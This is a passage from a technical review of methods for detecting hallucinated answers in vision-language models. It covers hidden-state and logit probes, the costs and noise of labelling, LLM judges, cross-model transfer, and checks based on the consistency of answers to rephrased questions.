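Miyazato and colleagues tested this on the models' own answers to open questions. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a reference. The table gives AUROC on CRAG-MM, a set of 3,874 image questions that often require outside knowledge.

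| Detector | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attention head | 0.787 | 0.842 | 0.744 |
| Several heads combined | 0.843 | 0.871 | 0.800 |
| Best single layer | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| Several layers combined | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
| Heads and layers combined | 0.849 | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Best single layer, without PCA | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.721 |

Combining probes helps a lot when each probe reads only one attention head. When probes read hidden states instead, a linear probe on one layer does almost as well as the full ensemble, and it does better on Llama-3.2-11B. PCA makes a much larger difference, about 0.09 to 0.10. On the smaller MMMU-Pro dataset, combining layers improved AUROC by 0.015 to 0.025 over a single layer, but the scores varied by at least that much between runs.

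These models got 80% to 84% of the CRAG-MM questions wrong. A test set of about 390 answers therefore has fewer than 80 correct ones, which is another reason to give little weight to a difference of 0.01. The judge also marked answers wrong for missing essential details, so the task is close to general error detection.

Running the ensemble roughly doubles the time per answer. Generating an answer took 2.5 seconds on its own, 4.6 seconds when the system also extracted hidden states, and 5.2 seconds when it extracted both signals. Almost all of the added time comes from collecting signals for every token; the classifiers add very little.

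### Leaving hidden states out

Other detectors use only the network's final outputs. *Diverging Towards Hallucination* (Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai, 2025) proposes MTRE, which reads logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The tested models have about 32,000 logits for each token, one for every entry in the vocabulary.

For each of the answer's first ten tokens, MTRE's classifier uses the logits to estimate the probability p that the answer is reliable. MTRE then adds up the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and flags the answer if the total is negative. For example, estimates of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 contribute 0.41, 0.41 and −1.39, for a total of about −0.58. MTRE therefore flags the answer, which would have passed on its first token alone. The sum treats each token as independent evidence, but neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the method may count much the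 same evidence several times.

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared MTRE with a linear probe on the first token's logits, averaging results over LLaVA-1.5-7B, mPLUG-Owl, LLaMA-Adapter V2 and MiniGPT-4.

| Task | First token, AUROC | MTRE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive questions (MAD-Bench) | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| Errors in counting circles | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Errors in counting triangles | 0.845 | 0.913 |
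| Errors in counting line crossings | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| Errors on MathVista | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| Errors in judging its own MathVista answers | 0.736 | 0.790 |

The first token was enough to identify deceptive questions, such as "What are the three cats doing?" beside a picture of two cats. The label in that task describes the question, so later tokens add little. They helped most when a model counted shapes or assessed its own answer. MTRE also uses a different classifier from the first-token probe, so some of the improvement may come from the classifier rather than the extra tokens.

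In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025) use far less information, relying only on the probability of each token that the model produced. They collected 350 image descriptions from LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, each with at least one hallucination. Annotators wrote four statements based on each description and labelled all 1,400 as true or false. A classifier received summary statistics of the token probabilities in the relevant passage, such as their mean and standard deviation.

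Logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, reached an AUROC of 0.606. Azachi and colleagues also ran the description through the model without the image, to measure how likely each word was under the language prior alone. Adding these probabilities raised the score to 0.615. Asking LLaVA directly whether each statement was correct gave 0.632, and asking a different model, PaliGemma, gave 0.757. Logistic regression on both LLaVA's verdict and its token probabilities scored 0.651, so the two approaches complement each other slightly.

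A full set of logits preserves most of the information in the last layer's hidden state, because the model computes the logits from that state with a fixed transformation and there are more logits than numbers in the state. It leaves out the earlier layers. In HALP, the best question-token layer came before the last one for seven of the eight models, but it beat the last layer by at most 0.03 for the six of those seven on which the probes worked well.

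Reducing each token to one probability discards much more information. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on M-HalDetect, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.784 for a last-layer probe, though only the probe was trained on labels. Azachi and colleagues' classifiers were also trained on labels but scored only about 0.6, on different data. Token-probability methods need very little storage and can work with a closed model if its provider returns the probabilities. MTRE doesn't have this advantage because it needs the full set of logits.

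### Linear and nonlinear probes

In the clearest test of whether more complex probes help, Lee and colleagues tried twelve on text models, and none improved on their linear probe's average AUROC of 0.952. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network of 256 hidden units that read the same layer changed AUROC by at most 0.002 across nine combinations of model and dataset.

The choice of layer and the strength of the weight penalty mattered more. Reading the last layer instead of the best one reduced the linear probe's average to 0.918. In a separate comparison on instruction-tuned models, a stronger weight penalty raised the linear probe's average from 0.935 to 0.957, while a neural network reached 0.950. A more complex probe can therefore appear to beat a linear one only because the linear one has too weak a penalty or reads the wrong layer.

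These comparisons used only ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers. In a small pilot, the direction that separated such pairs had an AUROC of only 0.477 on answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Liang and Wang in which nonlinear probes beat linear ones at judging individual tokens in free text.

Evidence from vision-language models is less direct but mostly agrees. On CRAG-MM, Miyazato and colleagues' linear probe on one PCA-compressed layer scored 0.818 to 0.863, while SAPLMA, an older three-layer network, scored 0.730 to 0.817. SAPLMA reads only the answer's last token, so the difference may not come from probe complexity alone. In Azachi and colleagues' tests, logistic regression did at least as well as two nonlinear classifiers, a support vector machine (0.597) and XGBoost (0.589).

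*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) reports a small improvement from replacing a probe's linear output layer with a nonlinear two-layer network, but gives no figures for the comparison. SHROOM-Visions is a competition in which teams mark exactly which characters of an answer are hallucinated, in English, French, Italian and Chinese. The probes were trained on hidden states from Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B as these models read the answers. Both versions of the probe used additional transformer layers before the output layer, so even the "linear" one could combine information from different tokens in complex ways.

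Ehsan and colleagues improved their probe greatly by giving it access to more of the image. They averaged the image-token states into a smaller set and let the probe attend to them while scoring each word, though using more than 256 averaged tokens brought little further benefit. Later additions to the probe had much less effect. With the 4-billion-parameter model, adding several prediction stages raised the overlap between predicted and annotated characters in English from 0.380 to 0.381. They conclude that the hidden states matter more than the probe's architecture, but leave open whether the probes detect anything about hallucination itself or just pick up on surface features of the wording.

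Kogilathota and colleagues do not report results for a linear probe in HALP, so it is unclear whether their AUROC of 0.92 depends on the probe's three hidden layers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each question-token probe has about 2 million trainable parameters but was trained on fewer than 500 wrong answers.

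## How many labelled answers does a probe need, and do they carry over to new data?

The largest hand-labelled set in the 2024 study of vision-language probes was M-HalDetect, from *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023). They used InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model, to generate four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators, who first had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy, marked stretches of text as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (subjective remarks, such as that trees add to the beauty of a street) or unsure. That averages 1,600 descriptions per annotator. Gunjal and colleagues don't report how long this took or how often the annotators agreed.

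Later researchers automated much of the labelling. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Sun, Atarashi and colleagues, 2025) used object detectors to label captions. *FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger vision-language model as a judge.

| Labels from | What they cover | Who or what did the labelling | Amount for training |
|---|---|---|---|
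| Gunjal and colleagues | 16,000 image descriptions (M-HalDetect) | Ten annotators | 12,800 |
| Li and colleagues | 500 image descriptions (IHAD) | Annotation by hand | About 330 |
| Azachi and colleagues | 1,400 statements about 350 images | Seven students | 1,000 |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | 10,000 answers from each of eight models | GPT-4, given a reference answer | 8,000 per model |
| Tong and colleagues | Answers from three models to several question sets | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, given the image and a reference answer | 2,000 per model and question set |
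| Sun and colleagues | 2,000 captions | Three object detectors | Up to 2,000 |
| *HalluWord* | 91,869 answers from six models | Two AI models, with human review | About 13,300 per model |

Li and colleagues used only part of M-HalDetect, about 3,000 descriptions of 764 photographs. They trained their classifier on two thirds of these, roughly 2,000 descriptions or 8,000 sentences. Their own IHAD descriptions, which average five sentences each, provided about 1,700 sentences for training.

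### How many labels are enough?

Training the same probe on increasing numbers of labelled answers and plotting its accuracy would show directly how many it needs. Each of these studies uses a single training size in its main experiments, so we can only compare roughly across studies.

With 2,000 labelled answers, and with training and test questions from the same set, Tong and colleagues' detector reached an average AUROC of 0.75 over three models and three question sets, compared with 0.71 for logistic regression. HALP's question-token probes had 8,000 labels and scored above 0.90 on seven of eight models. The extra labels may explain little of the difference, because most of HALP's questions are yes-or-no and its mix of topics helps the probe. The contrast on RAGTruth between text probes trained on about 400 and 15,090 answers was wider, but those probes also differed in design.

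The number of labels a probe needs depends on how many values it reads. With 2,000 training answers, a linear probe with about 4,000 weights can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones, so compression and weight penalties matter most when labels are scarce. Tong and colleagues reduce each internal signal to 64 values partly for this reason.

The total number of labelled answers can also be misleading, because a probe needs examples of both right and wrong answers. Better models give fewer wrong answers, so training a probe for them requires more labelling. In *HalluWord*'s training and validation data, 57% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 28% for the newer GLM-4.6V-Flash. Collecting 1,000 hallucinated answers would mean labelling about 1,750 answers from LLaVA and 3,600 from GLM. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gets about 6% of HALP's easier questions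 wrong, it would mean labelling nearly 17,000.

IHAD has the opposite problem, in that its passage-level scores rest on very few correct descriptions. About 83% of its 500 descriptions contain at least one error, so only about 85 are fully correct, and fewer than 60 of those would fall in the training set.

Testing a probe also requires labels. Azachi and colleagues set aside 200 of their 1,400 statements for choosing settings and another 200 for the final test. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of about 0.6 measured on 200 such statements has a standard error of 0.04, more than four times the 0.009 gain from adding probabilities from the language prior. They averaged over 100 random splits, which reduces the noise, but every split draws on the same 350 images.

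### Hand-made labels and answer keys

Human labels contain errors too. Gunjal and colleagues let annotators skip a few words in sentences with many segments and counted unmarked words as accurate, which can hide errors. When they converted the labels to whole sentences, they counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was marked inaccurate or unsure, so a correct sentence can be labelled inaccurate.

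M-HalDetect has an "analysis" category for subjective remarks, which Gunjal and colleagues grouped with accurate text when they reduced the labels to two. Their detector trained on these two labels gave subjective remarks very high scores, and the researchers suggest that such remarks are much easier to recognise than true factual statements. A detector can therefore gain accuracy on M-HalDetect by telling opinion from description, without checking anything against the image.

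Benchmark answer keys provide labels without extra annotation. Li and colleagues got 18,000 labelled entries from the three POPE sets and 9,050 from GQA by pairing each question with both "Yes" and "No". But a key only covers the question asked. If the reference answer to "How many dogs are there?" is "two", a simple match accepts "Two dogs, one with a red collar" even if there is no collar. *HalluWord* instructed its annotators to look for invented details even in answers that match the reference.

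Some reference answers are also ambiguous or wrong. Before labelling, *HalluWord* used GPT-6.1-sol to look for ambiguous reference answers and to separate real hallucinations from answers that differ from the reference but fit the image. A later human audit of 300 answers still found five questions unsuitable for the task.

### A language model as judge

Open-ended answers need a judge that can recognise different wordings of the same answer. Kogilathota and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the reference and the model's answer, but not the image. They told it to flag only invented objects, contradictions of the reference and completely incorrect information. Without the image, GPT-4 cannot check details that the reference leaves out, so it may label invented details as correct or accurate ones as hallucinated.

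GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 97% of 200 answers, which leaves six disagreements. Only about 11% of all the answers in the study were labelled as wrong. If the sample had the same proportion, it contained about 22 wrong answers, so six disagreements is a large number by comparison.

Small error rates in labels matter most when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a model gives 60 wrong answers and 940 right ones, and the judge catches all 60 but also flags 3% of the right answers at random. That adds 28 false labels, so almost a third of the answers labelled as hallucinated are in fact correct. A perfect detector would rank the 60 real errors at the top, but it could only guess about the other 28. Measured against these labels, its AUROC would be

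(60 × 1 + 28 × 0.5) / 88 = 0.84.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about this error rate, and HALP's best probe for it scored 0.92. So either GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer of that model's answers than in the example, or its mistakes followed a pattern that the probe could learn. In the second case, the probe would be predicting GPT-4's labelling mistakes as well as the model's errors.

### How FaithSCAN makes its labels

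Tong and colleagues let the judge see the image. They start from existing questions that have reference answers, and label each answer in four steps:

1. The model under test answers the question at a low temperature, so that it gives close to its most likely answer.
2. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the image, the question, the reference and the answer. It estimates the probability that the answer agrees with the reference and the image (entailment), that it conflicts with them (contradiction), or that the image doesn't settle the matter (uncertainty).
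3. The judge repeats this several times, and the system averages the probabilities.
4. The answer counts as hallucinated if contradiction and uncertainty together outweigh entailment.

For example, if two rounds give entailment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.45. The other two categories add up to 0.55, so the answer gets the label "hallucinated". An answer can therefore count as a hallucination because it adds details that the image neither confirms nor rules out.

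*FaithSCAN*'s detector then learns to predict these labels from the tested model's image-patch vectors and the probability, entropy and hidden state of each token in its answer. It summarises each of these signals separately and learns how much weight to give each summary. The judge has no role after training. The labels are specific to the tested model only because that model wrote the answers. The judge does not use the model's internal states, although Tong and colleagues describe the labels as model-driven.

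To check the labels, annotators judged 100 answers from each of four datasets and agreed with the judge on 95% to 99% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.80 on VQA v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, to 0.95 on POPE. The VQA v2 results imply that only about 15 of its 100 answers were hallucinated, so the 5% disagreement is again large compared with the number of hallucinations. Tong and colleagues also excluded ambiguous questions and faulty references from this check. Unless they removed such cases from the training data too, the training labels are probably noisier than these agreement rates suggest.

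In one case, the judge mistakenly accepted a model's answer that at least 6 pages were visible on a bed, when the reference answer was 8. A judge can also make the same errors as the model it assesses. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the three tested models, comes from the same family as the judge, and if both misread a picture in the same way, the wrong answer may be labelled correct in the training data.

*HalluWord* uses two judges from different companies, GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5. They marked exactly the same words as hallucinated in 83% of answers, and the team kept those labels. People reviewed the remaining answers, about 15,300, but for roughly half of them they only had to check the words on which the models differed. The labels could still be wrong where the models agreed. The human audit covered 300 answers in which both models had marked overlapping hallucinations, so it provides little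 evidence about errors that both missed.

### Object detectors as annotators

Sun and colleagues avoid both reference answers and a general-purpose judge. A language model lists the objects in a caption, and three object detectors (YOLO-World, Grounding DINO and TagCLIP) each give a confidence that the object is in the picture. A fixed formula combines the three confidences Y, D and T into a probability:

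p = σ(−1.73 + 2.67Y + 1.61D + 2.27T).

If the three detectors return confidences of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, the probability that the object is present is 0.84. If all three return zero, the probability is 0.15.

Like other object-level checks, this one ignores errors of number and position. If the detectors miss a small or partly hidden object, a correct caption that mentions it looks wrong.

The system introduces more errors when it turns object labels into token labels. It first marks the whole sentence around a missing object as inaccurate. Then, for each object that is present, it marks the surrounding phrase as accurate, where a phrase runs from one comma or full stop to the next. Suppose the caption is "A dog sits beside a bicycle" and the image shows a dog but no bicycle. The first rule marks every word as inaccurate. Taken literally, the second rule then changes them all back to accurate,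 because the dog and the bicycle are in the same phrase.

Even so, the classifier helped reduce hallucinations in captions for new photographs. Sun and colleagues used it to remove doubtful sentences from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 500 new photographs, then compared the captions with human annotations of the objects shown. With one of their settings, the share of mentioned objects that weren't there fell from 13.6% to 8.6%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 79.5% to 70.6%. Some of the improvement may come from position alone, since hallucinations tend to appear late in a caption. A version of the classifier that used hidden states computed without the image found inaccurate tokens nearly as well as one that used the ordinary hidden states, with F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.66. The best version used the difference between the two sets of hidden states and scored 0.72.

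Another way to get labels with little effort is to insert errors deliberately, so that their location is known in advance. *HalLoc* (2025) offers 155,000 samples with labels for individual tokens, and *HalluWord* classifies its errors as injected. These labels can be very precise, but the inserted errors may not resemble those that models make. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes for text did worse on natural errors when trained on artificial ones.

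### Labels for a new model

A probe trained on one model usually doesn't work on another. A linear probe can't run on a model whose hidden states have a different length. Even when the lengths match, an answer that conflicts with the image might raise the first number in one model's hidden state but the second number in the other's. A probe that puts all its weight on the first number would then fail on the second model.

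Researchers can still use old labelled answers by feeding them through a new model and training a new probe, as Li and colleagues did with InstructBLIP's descriptions, but the probe then learns from another model's mistakes. Sun and colleagues doubted that this would work well, even with better annotations, so they labelled LLaVA-1.5-7B's own captions instead, but they don't report a comparison of the two approaches.

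*HalluWord* tests a way to keep the old probe. The method, called OmniProbe, starts with a probe trained on labelled answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The new model answers the training questions, and nobody labels its answers. LLaVA then reads the same answers, which gives two hidden states for every word, one from each model. From these pairs the method learns a matrix W that converts the new model's states into LLaVA's format:

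converted state = W(h − m) + m′.

Here h is the new model's hidden state for a word, m is the average of its states, and m′ is the average of LLaVA's states after compression to 256 numbers. W is the matrix that brings the converted states closest to LLaVA's, with a penalty on large entries. The old probe then scores the converted states. Running LLaVA on the new model's answers is necessary only for learning W.

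The table compares OmniProbe with a similar probe trained on each model's own labels. The figures are F1 scores in percent for finding hallucinated words, so they don't measure response-level detection directly.

| Model that wrote the answers | Probe trained on its own labels | OmniProbe, trained on LLaVA's labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| InternVL2-4B | 58.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 55.2 | 53.0 |
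| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1 | 47.2 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.1 | 42.1 |

Without new labels, OmniProbe scored only 2 points lower for two of the models but 12 points lower for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Part of GLM's drop probably comes from the threshold, which OmniProbe also takes from LLaVA. In the test data, about 16% of LLaVA's words are hallucinated, compared with 6% of GLM's, so a threshold that suits LLaVA is likely to flag too many of GLM's words. OmniProbe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.90 for GLM and between 0.91 and 0.93 for the other new models. A small labelled sample from the new model might be enough to correct the threshold.

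GLM is also the only one of these models whose hidden states are the same length as LLaVA's. An older method, which aligns the two models' main directions of variation without pairing up words, reached an AUROC of only 0.52 on GLM. This supports the point that matching length is not enough.

A detector can work from the image and the finished answer, without the answering model's hidden states. Gunjal and colleagues fine-tuned InstructBLIP on M-HalDetect and used it to choose the best of 16 descriptions from two other models. The share of content that people judged truthful rose from 48% to 71% for mPLUG-Owl and from 81% to 83% for LLaVA.

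*HalluWord* reports a similar experiment with a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on labelled answers from five models. Fine-tuning raised its F1 on answers from a sixth model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 52.4 to 64.5. This was lower than its average of 70.1 on the five models used in training, but GPT-6.1-sol, which had no such training, showed almost as large a drop, from 70.5 on the five models to 65.8 on Qwen3.5-4B. Most of the drop therefore seems to be because Qwen3.5-4B's errors are harder to find. The labels carried over well here, but checking each answer requires running a second large model.

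### Labels for new questions

Applying a probe to a new kind of question is harder. Li and colleagues concluded that their classifier was robust because, when trained on POPE's "popular" set, it performed about as well across datasets as classifiers trained on each dataset separately.

How much these results show about transfer depends on how different the datasets are. The three POPE sets use the same 500 photographs and the same question wording, and differ only in how the absent objects are chosen, so a classifier trained on one set faces little that is new in the others. GQA adds attributes and relations, but its answers were also a supplied "Yes" or "No", so good results there can again come from the model's ability to answer the questions. Free descriptions would be a much more demanding test.

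Tong and colleagues report results on more varied questions, using answers that the models generated themselves. They keep the judge, the models and the number of training answers per dataset the same, so mainly the kind of question changes. The *HalLoc* questions are about objects and scenes, while HaloQuest includes many questions with a false premise, such as asking for the colour of earrings that a girl isn't wearing. The table gives *FaithSCAN*'s AUROC, averaged over the three models.

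| Trained on | Tested on *HalLoc* | Tested on HaloQuest | Tested on VQA v2 | Tested on POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HalLoc* | 0.757 | 0.438 | 0.621 | 0.646 |
| HaloQuest | 0.501 | 0.790 | 0.580 | 0.574 |
| VQA v2 | 0.605 | 0.713 | 0.711 | 0.672 |
| All datasets together | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.674 | 0.703 |

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the average was 0.75. When they came from different datasets, it was 0.59.

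The detector trained on *HalLoc* did worse than guessing on HaloQuest, so it tended to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. One possible reason is that the right answer to a false-premise question rejects the premise, as in "the earrings are not visible". A detector trained mostly on questions about things that are in the image may score such an answer as wrong.

Labels from VQA v2 carried over best. The detector trained on them did as well on HaloQuest as on new VQA v2 questions, though not as well as one trained on HaloQuest. The detector trained on HaloQuest, however, scored only 0.580 on VQA v2. Varied, everyday questions may be better training material than questions designed to provoke one kind of error.

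Tong and colleagues say that *FaithSCAN* transfers better than logistic regression. It scored higher in 18 of the 27 combinations of model, training set and test set, but its average AUROC was only 0.595, compared with 0.586 for logistic regression. Its lead was 0.04 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, so the more complex detector lost most of its advantage on new data.

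Training a detector on all the datasets together recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it still scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a detector trained only on the dataset being tested. It also required labels from those datasets, so the result doesn't show that mixed training prepares a detector for questions from datasets it wasn't trained on.

Probes on text models have the same weakness. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that probes for errors generalised poorly from one dataset to another, and concluded that models have no universal signal of truthfulness. HALP's scores of over 0.90 don't contradict this, because Kogilathota and colleagues mixed six benchmarks before dividing them into training and test data. The probes were therefore trained on questions from every benchmark in the test.

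Anyone who uses a probe on a new kind of question therefore needs some labelled answers to such questions, if only to test it. Without them, nobody could have told from the scores that the *HalLoc* detector was ranking HaloQuest's answers the wrong way round.

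## How can rephrased questions expose an unreliable answer?

A probe reads a vision-language model's hidden states, which companies that sell online access to the model don't usually share. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024) introduces a check for users who can only send images and questions and read the replies. The user asks the model several rephrased versions of the question about the same image and counts how often the original answer comes back.

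### Why a reliable answer should survive rewording

Some models return a confidence score with each answer, so a user could reject low-confidence answers. Khan and Fu tried this with BLIP, an early model with about 200 million parameters, fine-tuned on the everyday questions in VQA v2. They also used OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to make strong models fail.

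| BLIP's accuracy | VQA v2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 84% | 48% | 43% |
| The half with the highest confidence | 99% | 65% | 60% |

Confidence works well on familiar questions, but on the other two datasets more than a third of the most confident answers are wrong.

Khan and Fu base their alternative on the observation that a person who understands a question gives the same answer when it is reworded. They connect this to an older test for classifiers, which represent each input as a point in a space of features. If nearby points get different answers, the input lies close to a boundary between answers, and a tiny change could move it across. Researchers can test for this by moving the point slightly in several directions, but they need access to the model's internals. Users without that access can reword the question instead. A good model should represent two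 wordings of the same question as nearby points, so rewording a question is roughly equivalent to sampling a point near the original.

This argument assumes that the model places rewordings close together, which may not be true of a question it misinterprets. If the answers to the rewordings disagree, the original question could be near a boundary, or the model could have scattered the rewordings. Either is a reason to distrust the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because a wrong answer can also lie far from any boundary.

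### From the answer back to new questions

Khan and Fu call their measure neighbourhood consistency. It takes five steps:

1. The model under test answers the original question. Call this answer a₀.
2. A smaller model, the question generator, receives the image and a₀ and writes a question that a₀ would answer.
3. The model under test answers the new question about the same image.
4. If the answer is a₀ again, it counts as an agreement.
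5. After k rounds of steps 2 to 4, the score is the number of agreements divided by k.

The generator never sees the original question. Khan and Fu built it from a pretrained version of BLIP and trained it on VQA v2 with the usual task reversed, so that it learned to predict the question from the image v and the correct answer a. For a question with tokens y₁ to y_N, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, a, v).

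To get varied questions, they sample each token at random from the smallest set of likely tokens that covers 90% of the probability.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog on a rug in front of a sofa. Asked "What is the dog lying on?", the model wrongly answers "sofa". With k = 5, the next steps might go like this:

| Generated question | Model's answer | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the dog lying on? | sofa | yes |
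| Where is the dog sleeping? | floor | no |
| What is the dog resting on? | rug | no |
| What is behind the dog? | sofa | yes |
| What is the animal lying on? | rug | no |

The score is 2/5 = 0.4, so a system that requires at least four agreements would withhold the answer. Neither agreement is evidence for "sofa". The first generated question repeats the original, so a model that always selects its most likely answer was certain to give the same answer. In the fourth row, "sofa" is the right answer to a different question. Repeats also occur in Khan and Fu's published examples, so five generated questions can provide fewer than five separate tests.

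Step 4 requires an exact match, so "couch" would count as disagreeing with "sofa". Khan and Fu limit this problem by making the model choose from a standard list of common answers for each dataset, so they don't need an entailment model. Free-form answers would require some other way to recognise equivalent wordings.

### Answering only when the questions agree

Khan and Fu tested BLIP, the similarly sized ALBEF and an 11-billion-parameter version of BLIP-2, all since superseded. They used up to five generated questions for each original, selected the answers that reached a given number of agreements, and measured coverage at risk within that group. Answers with five agreements all have the same agreement score, so something else must rank them, evidently the model's confidence. The tests therefore show what agreement adds to confidence, rather than how well agreement works alone.

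The table gives coverage on OK-VQA.

| Agreements required | BLIP, 10% risk | BLIP, 20% risk | BLIP, 30% risk | ALBEF, 10% risk | ALBEF, 20% risk | ALBEF, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all questions) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| At least 3 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| All 5 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

At 20% risk, BLIP can answer 25% of all OK-VQA questions using confidence alone. The higher coverage of 44% applies only to questions with five agreements, which make up about 40% of OK-VQA. Answering only those questions, the system would cover 0.44 × 0.40, or about 18%, of the full dataset at the same error rate.

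The other 60% of questions are spread roughly evenly over the five lower levels of agreement, so we can make the same estimate for each requirement.

| Agreements required (BLIP, 20% risk) | Share of all questions in the group | Coverage within the group | Share of all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.25 | 25% |
| At least 1 | 88% | 0.30 | 26% |
| At least 2 | 76% | 0.33 | 25% |
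| At least 3 | 64% | 0.37 | 24% |
| At least 4 | 52% | 0.38 | 20% |
| All 5 | 40% | 0.44 | 18% |

Rejecting only the answers with no agreements may help slightly, but the one-point difference is within the error of these estimates. Stricter requirements reject too many right answers to be worthwhile.

An answer that stays the same when the question is rephrased is somewhat more likely to be correct, but it is still often wrong. BLIP gets 52% of all OK-VQA questions wrong, compared with 40% to 45% of those where its answer agrees across all five rephrasings.

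On VQA v2, coverage at 5% risk is 0.77 for all questions and 0.92 for those with five agreements. The paper reports identical VQA v2 figures for BLIP and ALBEF. These figures match BLIP's accuracy elsewhere in the paper, so the ALBEF table was probably copied by mistake. Khan and Fu give only curves for BLIP-2, from which they conclude that a generator with 200 million parameters can identify risky questions for a model more than 50 times its size.

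The results are weakest on AdVQA. At 30% risk, BLIP's coverage falls from 0.09 for all questions to 0.04 within the group with five agreements, although ALBEF's rises from 0.07 to 0.12. Only about a sixth of the 10,000 questions have five agreements, so BLIP's 0.04 represents roughly 70 answers and could easily change with a few more errors. The error rate for the whole group is more reliable, but it also shows little benefit from agreement. BLIP gets 57% of all AdVQA questions wrong and still gets between 50% and 55% wrong when all five generated questions agree. One likely reason is that people chose these questions because they fooled strong models, and a model may repeat a confident mistake when the question is reworded.

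### What the agreement score measures

Many of the generated questions ask something different from the original. When the original question was "What type of food are the people eating?" and the answer was "big sandwich", the generator produced "what is the little girl holding?" and "why are the people hungry?" Khan and Fu acknowledge this and suggest calling them "pseudo-rephrasings". They argue that a generated question can differ in meaning from the original as long as it should have the same answer. If the model understands the image, it should give that answer to both.

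The generator therefore needs the model's answer, a₀, so that it can write new questions that should all have that same answer. If it wrote arbitrary questions about the image, even a reliable model would give a different answer to each, and counting how often those answers agree with a₀ would be pointless.

A wrong answer can lead to questions that fail this check. Given a picture of a surfer and the answer "unicorns", the generator wrote "what animals are in the water?" A model that uses the image is unlikely to reply "unicorns", so its answer would disagree with the original and reveal the error. But the question assumes there are animals in the water, and a model could accept that false premise. Khan and Fu attribute this tendency to the training data, which contains few questions about things that are absent.

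A more serious problem is that the generator isn't given the original question. Suppose a photograph shows a dog but no cat, and a model answers "yes" to both "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" The generator receives the same photograph and the same "yes" each time, so the two answers get the same score apart from sampling noise, although only one is right. The problem is smaller for specific answers, which fit fewer questions about a picture. The agreement score therefore tests whether the answer fits the image more than whether it answers the question.

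Poorly chosen questions also cause false alarms. For the answer "scissors", one generated question was "what are the scissors being used for?", which "scissors" cannot correctly answer. Even a fair question can change a correct answer if it asks for a different format. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports that three newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL, lost more than 15% of their correct open-ended answers on GQA when the questions became yes-or-no or multiple-choice. If each new question independently had a 15% chance of changing a right answer, only 44% of right answers would stay the same across all five questions.

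Smaller changes in wording can also change a model's answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested rewordings of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Replacing a term with a synonym changed 6% to 8% of answers, while changing "Is there X?" to a form such as "Can X be identified?" changed 25% to 35%. Agreement on four out of five rewordings can therefore be strong or weak evidence that an answer is reliable, depending on how the wording varied.

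### Wrong answers that survive rewording

True rewordings avoid some of these problems. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested them on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model wrote ten equivalent versions of each question in NaturalBench, a dataset that pairs every question with two images that have different answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to every version for 67% of the questions. It was right on 85% of these, compared with 78.7% overall.

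These figures imply that the model was about 66% accurate on the questions where its answer changed. For every 1,000 questions, a system that rejected every answer that changed would stop about 112 wrong answers and 218 right ones. About 100 wrong answers, nearly half of the total, would pass because the model repeated them for every wording of the question. Rewording provided information beyond the model's confidence, since the correlation between answer consistency and confidence was only 0.28.

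A model's answer may stay the same when a question is reworded because the model relies on the language prior rather than the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced X-rays with a blank grey image and found that MedGemma-27B still gave the same answer to 85% of questions about whether a finding was present. On these questions, its answers changed under rewording only 9.4% of the time. The smaller MedGemma-4B changed its answers more often (18.2%) and kept the same answer without the X-ray less often (66%). This pattern did not hold for a third model, CheXagent, which changed its answers under rewording more often than MedGemma-4B (28.1%) but also kept the same answer without the X-ray more often (71.2%).

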